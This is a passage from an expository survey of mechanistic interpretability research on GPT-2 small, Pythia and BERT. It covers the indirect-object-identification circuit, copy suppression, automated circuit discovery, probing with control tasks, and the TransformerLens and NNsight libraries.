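2. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pick up this information from the second "John". Their output makes the next group of heads attend less to "John".
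3. Name mover heads, also at "to", attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, which changes a head's effect along one route without changing its other effects. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the scores with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. Three heads, the name movers, stood out as supporting the right answer. The researchers then looked for the heads that influence those three, and so on back to the early layers.

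Path patching shows which heads affect which others, but learning what each head does takes other experiments. To test whether the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name. Altering the position in the signals that reach these heads reduced the lead by at least 88% as much as patching the heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect.

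### Three tests of the circuit

Let $F(C)$ be the average lead when the heads in circuit $C$ work normally and every other head outputs its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The first test, faithfulness, compares $F(C)$ with $F(M)$, where $M$ is the whole model. $F(C)$ was 0.46 lower, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the whole model's lead.

That sounds good, but a much smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model. A model might contain two copies of the same mechanism, and either copy would pass this test alone. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by checking whether the circuit and the model react in the same way to damage. For any set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the quantity

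$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If $C$ is one of two copies and $K$ is all of it, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works, so the difference is large.

For the IOI circuit, the difference was small when the researchers chose $K$ at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal lead. The circuit is therefore missing something, but they could not identify it because the sets they found mixed heads from several classes.

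The third test, minimality, checks whether every head is needed. Removing any one of them changed the lead by at least 1% once certain other heads were gone. None of the tests covers the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left in place. The model cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

The circuit suggested a way to make GPT-2 small fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting repeated names, a second "Mary" should cause an error. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives the drink, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

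### Backup heads and copy suppression

When the researchers removed all three name movers at once, the lead fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, copied "Mary" to the output instead. Two more heads, the negative name movers, were already lowering the score of "Mary" before the removal. Backup heads are a serious problem for ablation because they can make the most important heads in a circuit look dispensable.

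In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained one of the negative heads, head 7 in layer 10, by studying it on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love". The head lowers that score, which makes "war" more likely. On IOI prompts, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head lowers its score even though it is the correct answer.

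To measure how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything it does except copy suppression. They compared how far the model's predictions moved, $D_{\text{keep}}$, with how far they moved when the head's direct effect was removed altogether, $D_{\text{remove}}$. The share explained was

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{keep}}}{D_{\text{remove}}} = 76.9\%$$

The measurement used general text, so it is much more informative about the head than its role in IOI is. The label "negative name mover" accurately described what the head did on one kind of sentence, but described its main function poorly.

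Copy suppression also explains part of the model's apparent self-repair. Without the name movers, nothing strongly predicts "Mary", so the negative heads stop lowering its score. For example, if the name movers added 3 points and the negative heads subtracted 1, removing the name movers would lower the score by only 2. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on IOI to the two negative heads. Wang and colleagues had guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but copy suppression also appears in models trained without dropout.

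The backup heads seemed to need a separate explanation, since they contribute little until the name movers are gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing has to switch on. Instead of deleting a component, they vary the strength $\lambda$ of its signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (favouring neither answer) to −1 (favouring the opposite answer). The contribution of a later component $r$ then follows roughly a straight line:

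$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$. The component then contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 point when the signal is gone. Someone who measured only those two cases would conclude that an inactive component had started compensating for the lost signal, although the same rule determined its contribution in both cases.

In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted such a line, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues found similar lines in four larger models. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at other strengths with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, which is evidence against a sudden switch. Ahmad and colleagues concede that another smooth curve might fit as well. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small did not fit, so this may not fully explain self-repair.

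### The circuit as an answer key

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which automates that step. ACDC starts at the output and works back through the model, testing one connection at a time. It replaces the value a connection carries with the value it has on an altered prompt, and permanently removes the connection if this changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold $\tau$.

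One test used another circuit that researchers had already found by hand in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model prefers endings above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and all 68 were in the published circuit. The IOI circuit that Conmy and colleagues show contains only heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. But Conmy and colleagues say that ACDC is not robust. Its results depended heavily on how they altered the prompts, and its IOI results were worse when they set it to preserve the model's preference for one name over the other rather than all the model's predictions.

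Later researchers used the hand-found circuit to evaluate new methods. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) treats it as ground truth, and *CircuitKIT* checks six algorithms against the published heads. This is a reasonable way to test whether a method works, but it is less suitable for ranking two good methods, because the published circuit failed the hardest completeness test. A method would score lower for finding a component that Wang and colleagues had missed.

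Well-known circuits cause another problem when the method being graded is itself a language model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit, including its name movers and S-inhibition heads, but wrongly credits it to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. The rest of the answer is accurate enough that an AI agent could appear to rediscover the circuit when it is only recalling it.

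*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists several practical reasons for researchers to still choose this task: the answer is a single token, the templates are easy to vary, and there is earlier work to compare with. GPT-2 small was also the only model size at which all six of *CircuitKIT*'s algorithms fitted comfortably in memory.

### Different settings, different circuits

Two competent analysts who look for the IOI circuit with the same software but different reasonable settings may find different circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often this happens. The European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, prompted the study. Such documentation is of little use if a second analyst would have written something incompatible.

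Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small, taking the settings from published code and fixing them before the main experiment. The combinations varied the search method, what replaces a removed activation, how the prompts are altered, the metric, the size threshold, the wording and the sample of prompts. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A simple program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers mattered most and how large the circuit was.

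If $n_c$ of the $N$ circuits lead to statement $c$, the chance that two different circuits lead to different statements is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

This came to 73.2%. The most common statement, for 41.1% of the circuits, was that the behaviour was in the early layers and spread over many components. The next most common, for 28.5%, was that it was in a few components in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

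The 73.2% is less alarming than it looks. About 60% of the circuits had either ten connections or 10,000, so many of the pairs compare a tiny circuit with a huge one. Accuracy also rose with size, from 51% to 95%. On a choice between two names, 51% is close to chance, so a circuit with that accuracy explains almost nothing, and Wang and colleagues would have rejected it as unfaithful. The contradiction between "early" and "late" also comes partly from the statements themselves, since the hand-found circuit has important heads in both.

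When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored the parts of the statements about size, the statements differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for randomly chosen connections. Circuits with at least 5,000 connections always led to the same statement, but so did random sets that large. Among circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, the full statements differed between 34% and 58% of the time. A single run with default settings is therefore weak evidence about which layers matter.

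Different circuits might still do the same thing, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* after varying how common the prompts' words were in tests of five Pythia models. Mahale considers this the strongest objection and tested it by checking whether the circuits got the same prompts right. Their results matched on about 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both could be right. Mahale had planned a repeat on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

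### What Pythia makes it possible to ask

OpenAI didn't publish GPT-2's training text or training checkpoints. Researchers who study only GPT-2 small can't tell when a circuit formed, what text the model had been trained on by then, or whether the circuit would also have formed in a larger model.

EleutherAI built *Pythia* to answer such questions. The model card on Hugging Face lists 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on the Pile with duplicates removed. The eight models trained on each version read the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps up to the final step, 143,000.

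Two Pythia models at step 50,000 have trained on exactly the same text, so a difference between them can't come from the data. EleutherAI also published tools for reconstructing the training data used at each step, which made Pythia a natural choice for studying memorisation.

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman and colleagues (2023) used smaller models and a large model's own early checkpoints to predict what the large model would memorise. They wanted to warn developers early if a model was going to memorise something undesirable, such as private information. The large model did memorise most of the sequences these methods flagged, but the methods that used the least compute missed many others, which for this purpose is usually a worse mistake than a false alarm.

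*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found signs of memorisation much earlier, within the first 1% of training. The model's average loss on text it would later memorise separated from its average loss on comparison text after 256 steps for one group of sequences and 1,000 steps for another. This result and the earlier one may be compatible, because a difference between averages may be too small to identify individual sequences.

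Neither comparison shows that training on a particular sequence caused the model to memorise it, since some text is easy to predict anyway. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci and colleagues (2024) used Pythia's fixed data order to separate memorisation from this general predictability. They compared how much a model improves at predicting a sequence after training on it with how much it improves on sequences it hasn't trained on yet. This requires both the checkpoints and the exact order of the data, so it would be impossible with GPT-2.

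The range of model sizes also matters. In a pilot study of 1,000 sequences, *Beyond Frequency* (2025) found that the memorisation rate tripled between the 70-million- and 12-billion-parameter models. Because all the models had read the same text, larger training sets can't explain the increase.

### Circuits during training

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers and copy suppression heads appeared after similar amounts of text in models of different sizes, as others had found for induction heads. The IOI circuit kept the same overall method even when individual heads dropped out and others replaced them. Late in training, the components of some circuits changed considerably. Circuits in larger models generally had more components.

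This supports part of what Wang and colleagues found, using models they had not studied. The method seems to generalise better than the list of attention heads does.

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this turnover on IOI in Pythia-160M. For pairs of prompts with different answers, they patched a set of heads from one prompt into the other at the last token. A set counts as sufficient if this switches the model to the other answer more than 90% of the time. The sets are much smaller than Wang and colleagues' circuit because they include only the heads that deliver the answer at the end.

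In the run they followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, so the model's answers would not have revealed that its internals were changing. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head could switch the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set of heads they found grew from one to five.

### Why extra seeds matter

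The original Pythia has one training run per model, so researchers can't use it to test whether a result depends on the seed. An earlier release, MultiBERTs (Sellam et al., 2022), addressed this problem for BERT with 25 models trained on BERT's recipe with different seeds. But all are the same size, and only five have intermediate checkpoints, 28 for each.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for Pythia on a larger scale. They added nine new runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and released about 7,000 checkpoints. Each run has new starting weights and also a new arrangement of the data, so a difference between two runs could come from either. The suite stops at 410 million parameters because of the cost.

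Overall performance was very consistent across the 50 runs. Only two, both of 410-million-parameter models, had unusual final accuracy, and both had sudden jumps in their loss during training. But equally accurate models can still give different answers, and on multiple-choice questions the agreement between seeds settled at a kappa of about 0.5.

van der Wal and colleagues also tried to detect bad runs from statistics of the weights. A method fitted to runs with 31 million parameters could pick out the two unusual runs with 410 million. It needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to do so reliably, which is too late to save much computing time.

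### When heads form, and where

Researchers comparing models trained from different seeds need to decide what counts as finding the same mechanism twice. They can't match attention heads by number, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways mechanisms can correspond. They might do the same job, form at the same time in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. A finding can generalise in only some of these ways.

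Trott tested timing and depth on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For a text of $n$ tokens, a head's score is the average attention it pays to the token just before:

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_2 + a_3 + \dots + a_n}{n-1}$$

where $a_k$ is the share of the head's attention at token $k$ that goes to the token before it. A score of 0.8 means that 80% of the head's attention goes to the previous token. Trott followed the highest-scoring head in each model through 16 checkpoints.

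These heads appeared around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens, in every model size and seed. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. In larger models the heads formed slightly earlier and became more specialised. Their depth was less predictable. In the smallest model the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and across sizes the heads tended only weakly towards the middle layers.

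The timing result is less precise than the correlations suggest. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 but none in between, so a head that formed at step 600 looks the same as one that formed at step 900. Trott also measured only where the heads attend and did not intervene to test what they do. The whole analysis ran on a laptop, using models that would have been far too expensive for most researchers to train. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) has since used the smallest model's seeds in the same way to check whether heads that may help with ambiguous words form at similar times and places.

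He and colleagues did intervene, and found larger differences between seeds. All ten runs of Pythia-160M were between 91% and 99% accurate on IOI. In two runs, a single head was enough to switch the answer. Four runs needed two heads, three needed three, and in the last the smallest sufficient set they found had five. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture but different seeds needed two each.

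Some of this variation comes from the cut-off, because a head that succeeds 91% of the time counts as sufficient but one at 89% does not. But the best single head switched the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and only 23.6% in another, and that difference does not depend on the cut-off.

Results near the cut-off are also hard to confirm. He and colleagues prove that any test of such a claim with error rate $\alpha$ needs on average at least

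$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

interventions, where $D$ is how much information each one gives for telling the model apart from the most similar model in which the claim is false. Near the cut-off, $D$ shrinks with the square of the distance to it, so halving the distance makes the test four times as expensive. In their GPT-2 models, simply measuring the success rate on 100 prompts led to the wrong conclusion 38% of the time when a claim was false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts this still happened 16% of the time.

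### Facts against copying, on a third model

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu and colleagues, 2024) studied how models respond when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. Given the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", for example, the model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". The study found that a few specialised heads largely determine the outcome in both GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. A 2025 replication reproduced the finding on the original models but showed that it did not generalise well.

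Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reran the experiments on both models. The original paper had said that each model knew the facts in its dataset, but GPT-2 small gave the right answer to only 5,179 of its 10,000 basic prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the data to correct this, then confirmed most of the findings, including the specialised heads. In GPT-2 small, the two important heads are the negative name movers from the IOI circuit. They favour "Apple" by suppressing the copied "Google", as expected from copy suppression. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%.

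Results were weaker on Llama 3.1 8B, the model they added. Only one head strongly favoured the copied answer. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Llama may use more heads for this, or the logit lens, which they used to find the heads, may work less well on it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

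The original finding also depended on the prompts. When Dotsinski and colleagues asked "What company developed iPhone?" instead of repeating the sentence, GPT-2 small gave the factual answer about half the time, without any intervention. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and many of those contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Strengthening the two heads made factual answers win only in those two categories and one other.

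GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B were tested on prompts of the same form, so their agreement could not show how much the result depended on the prompts, although it had looked like good evidence of generality because Pythia 6.9B is more than fifty times larger. Comparing Pythia models of different sizes likewise cannot show how much a result depends on the design they share. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) therefore compares circuits for IOI and other tasks in three Pythia models and three Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba.

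### Simpler text and simpler weights

Two other releases make language models easier to study by changing how people train them. TinyStories, which Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research published in 2023, is a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote with the vocabulary of a small child. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn to write fluent stories from it, so it is practical to train many versions and change the architecture. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) used TinyStories to train models that learn to switch off some of their own units, then used ACDC to look for an IOI circuit in them. It changed the names, places and objects in the prompts to suit the stories.

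OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from November 2025, are trained on Python code rather than ordinary text, with almost all their weights forced to zero. Each unit can then connect to only a few others, and the circuits for simple tasks are much smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. One circuit determines whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. An early MLP detects the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end. A person can check every connection in such a circuit, which nobody has done for IOI in GPT-2 small. However, these models take far more computing power to train than ordinary ones of the same ability, and an ordinary model may match quotation marks in some other way.

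## Probing toolkits and libraries for reading and editing activations

The studies of GPT-2 small and Pythia relied on shared software as well as shared weights. The first widely used tools came out in 2018, when many language researchers worked with networks that compress a sentence into one vector. Each group tested its vectors with its own code, and many of the test sets were so small that a slightly different classifier could change which network scored best. *SentEval* gave researchers a common set of tests and default settings.

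A user supplies a function that takes a batch of sentences and returns a vector for each. The toolkit then trains a classifier (linear by default) on the vectors and reports how well it performs. Since the function can wrap any model, researchers can compare networks with entirely different internal structures.

SentEval's original tests mostly measured how useful the vectors were for tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. A high score on these tests doesn't show what information the vectors contain. The ten probing tasks that Conneau and colleagues released two months later each test for a single property, with 100,000 training sentences per task. Some properties are superficial, such as sentence length. Others concern grammar or meaning, such as the tense of the main verb or whether someone has replaced a word with one that doesn't fit.

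These are some of their results, as percentages of correct answers. The BiLSTM is a network that reads the sentence in both directions.

| Source of the sentence vector | Tense | Singular or plural subject | Replaced word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority guess) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Average of the word vectors | 89.1 | 82.1 | 54.2 |
| Untrained BiLSTM | 89.2 | 85.8 | 73.3 |
| BiLSTM trained to translate into French | 89.5 | 90.3 | 73.2 |
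| BiLSTM trained to parse | 90.9 | 95.1 | 73.2 |
| Estimated ceiling | 85.0 | 88.0 | 81.2 |

The results in the tense column are less impressive than they look because the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs in 95.2% of the test sentences, so an average over all the words is enough to predict it. An automatic parser supplied the labels, and the ceiling for tense and number is the share of those labels that were correct. The parsing network beats the ceiling because it was trained on the same parser's output and reproduced its mistakes.

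The untrained BiLSTM has the most awkward result in the table. It starts from pretrained word vectors and its own weights are random, yet it does as well as the trained networks on the replaced-word task. Conneau and colleagues concluded that the architecture itself must favour useful sentence vectors, though they could not explain how it detects a replaced word.

### BERT's layers

Edge probing, which Tenney and colleagues released in 2019, applies the same idea to parts of a sentence. The researcher marks one or two stretches of text, and the probe labels them. In "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", for instance, the probe might predict whether "Disney" and "it" refer to the same thing. The probe receives only the activations at the marked words, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must have come through the model.

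Probes on the 12-layer BERT averaged 86.3 across eight kinds of label, compared with 75.1 for probes given only BERT's initial word vectors. Most of the improvement was in grammar. Tenney and colleagues also randomised the layers of ELMo, an earlier language model, and found that its learned weights accounted for a little over 70% of its improvement over plain word vectors, while the architecture alone accounted for the rest.

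Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used the same tasks to find out where in BERT each kind of information becomes readable. They trained a series of probes, the first with access to the word vectors only, the next with layer 1 as well, and so on. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement from adding layer $\ell$, the average layer at which the probe gets an example right is roughly

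$$\frac{\sum_{\ell \ge 1} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell \ge 1} \Delta_\ell}$$

Suppose the score is 70 with word vectors alone and rises to 80, 86 and 88 as three layers are added one at a time. The improvements are 10, 6 and 2, so the average layer, weighted by improvement, is $(10 + 12 + 6)/18 \approx 1.6$.

In the 24-layer BERT, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Engineers used to arrange the separate programs of a language-processing system in this order, hence the title. Individual sentences could depart from it. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on early layers labelled "toronto" a place. The label changed to an organisation (the sports team) once the probes for semantic roles had identified Toronto as the one being beaten.

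The title "BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" suggests more than the experiment can support. In a pipeline, each stage uses the output of the one before. Probes can't show that BERT's stages do this, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick themselves warn.

### Control tasks

A probe can do well on an untrained network because the probe itself learns the task from labelled examples. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes to label parts of speech, and the probe on an untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the probe on the best trained one. When trained on only 1% of the labelled sentences, the probe on the untrained network did worse than giving every word its most common label.

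Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough examples, the probe memorised which combinations of neighbouring words go with which labels. To do this, it would need to recover the neighbouring words from the activations, so they tested whether probes could identify those words. Probes did this better with the untrained network than with any trained one.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always be an adverb and "quickly" always a preposition. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define

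$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe is very slightly more accurate on the real labels, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because it does nearly as well on random labels.

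Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, the usual way of keeping probes simple, did not reliably raise selectivity. In the task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one hidden layer scored higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

Selectivity can also change conclusions about layers. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps probes memorise. Edge probing uses probes with hidden layers, so the order found in BERT could partly reflect how easily probes can memorise from each layer. The probes that Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained on word vectors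 alone remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they don't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time, so the best possible strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompts the language model for the answer instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on the control task's random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A large model can evidently help with learning arbitrary labels, in which case accuracy on the control task no longer measures the probe alone.

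*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the length of the shortest message that could transmit all the labels to someone who already has the activations, instead of choosing a probe by its selectivity. The message is short if the probe picks up a general rule from a few examples and long if it has to memorise each word. Zhang and Bowman's experiment with 1% of the labels relied on the same difference.

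Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to new questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising an activation's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat their controls.

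### Testing on random networks

Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But a control task only randomises the labels, leaving the network unchanged, so it doesn't show whether training put the property there. Testing that requires probing a network with random weights on the original labels, as Conneau and colleagues had done.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers deliberately made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper produces a similar result using a BERT model with entirely random weights. On 300 film reviews, some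 of the model's activations correlate with whether the review is positive, and a probe predicts this better than chance.

Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the correlations, but a probe's success on a random network can be real. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn that the vector for "terrible" goes with bad reviews. The proposed test therefore compares the trained network with $B$ randomised copies. If $T$ is the probe's score on the trained network and $T_b$ its score on copy $b$, then

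$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

If three of 100 copies do at least as well as the trained network, $p = 4/101 \approx 0.04$. Twenty copies are enough to get $p$ below 0.05 if none of them does at least as well as the trained network.

The paper applies the test to three probing experiments, with 100 randomised networks in each:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Every layer was far better than guessing, but none was significantly better than the random networks, though later layers came closer.
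- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
- **The locations of places in Pythia-160M.** Here the copies kept the trained word vectors and randomised everything after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end. The trained layers did somewhat better, and by the final layers the difference was clearly significant.

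The sentiment result shows that "better than guessing" was the wrong standard, but it doesn't prove that BERT doesn't represent sentiment. The experiment used 1,000 sentences and one simple way of averaging over words, and a larger one might find a difference. The Pythia result also illustrates the problem with that standard, because the model has learned something about geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

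Interventions can also mislead when a network contains two copies of a mechanism. The completeness test for the IOI circuit addresses this problem. In the IOI paper's smallest example, a network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two components $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off one component leaves the output unchanged, so the other looks like the whole circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since the two are equally small. Setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 shows that $B$ is not the whole circuit, because the network outputs 1 when $B$ alone would give 0. The same experiment on $B$ rules out $A$ alone.

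### Hook points and caches

Extra interventions like these are much easier to try if each takes seconds to set up. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens, originally called EasyTransformer, after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and found the public tools frustrating. He borrowed heavily for its interface from Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool that let researchers attach their own code to chosen points inside a model.

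Nanda wanted as little delay as possible between having an idea and seeing the result. A researcher who waits ten seconds for each result instead of a day can try twenty experiments and follow up whatever looks odd, rather than having to plan a few carefully. Much of the work on circuits has been this kind of exploration.

The library puts a hook point at each intermediate value that a researcher is likely to want, such as the residual stream entering a layer or a head's attention weights. Normally a hook point passes its value along unchanged, but a researcher can use it in two ways:

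- **Reading.** One command runs the model and saves the activations in a cache, where each has a name. In the cache for a prompt, `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` holds the attention weights of every head in the first layer.
- **Editing.** The researcher writes a function and names a hook point. When the run gets there, the library gives the activation to the function and continues with whatever comes back.

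The patching experiment with the two landmarks takes one command to cache the activations from the Eiffel Tower run and another to overwrite a vector in the Colosseum run.

### An experiment as a graph

This works well for a model that fits on the researcher's own machine, but a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory, spread over many devices. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) found a gap between the models that interpretability papers study and the best open models, and wanted to close it. Researchers describe an experiment using their library, NNsight, and can run it on a separate machine supplied by the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF).

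One of their examples edits three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The truth is the", the model would continue with "truth". If one sets the three neurons in layer 16 to 10 at the last token, it continues with "lie" instead. With ordinary hooks in PyTorch, the software library that most of these models run on, the central part looks roughly like this:

```python
def edit(module, inputs):
    inputs[0][:, -1, neurons] = 10

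handle = layer.register_forward_pre_hook(edit)
result = model(**tokens)
handle.remove()
```

The researcher defines the edit as a function, attaches it to the right part of the network, runs the model and detaches the function. If the researcher forgets to detach it, the function will also edit every later run. TransformerLens works the same way but has convenient names for the attachment points and can detach the function automatically.

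In NNsight the edit looks like an ordinary assignment:

```python
with model.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    layer.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
```

Before anything runs, NNsight records the two indented lines as an intervention graph, a list of operations and the places where they connect to the model. These connections either take a value out of the model or put one back in. When the block ends, NNsight inserts the graph into the model's computation and runs everything together. Researchers use `save` to mark the values they want back. An edit can't depend on a value that the edit itself would change, so a researcher can't use the result of layer 10 to set an activation in layer 3 in the same run.

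Because the graph is separate from the model, NNsight can send it to NDIF with `remote=True`. NDIF keeps large models loaded and runs many people's experiments on the same copy. On an ordinary computing cluster, each researcher would have to reserve machines and load the weights first. Other researchers can also store a graph and rerun it later, which should make experiments on very large models easier to replicate.

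NNsight's delayed execution makes exploratory work harder. Inside a hook function, a researcher can print an activation and decide what to do next, but in NNsight, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, the activation doesn't exist until the code block has ended. The library can still check in advance that the arrays have compatible sizes. Researchers using the remote service also depend on its operators to load the model they want to study.

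### Rewritten weights

For most of its history, TransformerLens copied a model's published weights into its own version of a transformer and ran that instead of the original. By default, it also rewrote the weights to make them easier to analyse, which in exact arithmetic leaves the model's predictions the same.

One step deals with layer normalisation. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its spread, giving a vector $n$. It then multiplies each entry by a learned number from a list $\gamma$ and adds another from a list $\beta$. If the component's weights and bias are $W$ and $b$, one can move the learned numbers into them:

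$$(\gamma \odot n + \beta)\,W + b = n\,\big(\text{diag}(\gamma)\,W\big) + (\beta W + b)$$

The right-hand side has the same form as before, with new weights and a new bias, and the normalisation no longer has any learned parameters.

TransformerLens also centres the tokens' scores around zero. This doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose a head adds 5 points to "Rome" and 4 to every other token. It appears to contribute 5 points to "Rome" with the original weights, but about 1 after centring. The lead of "Rome" over "Paris" is 1 point in both cases, which is one reason to measure the difference between two answers' scores instead of a single score.

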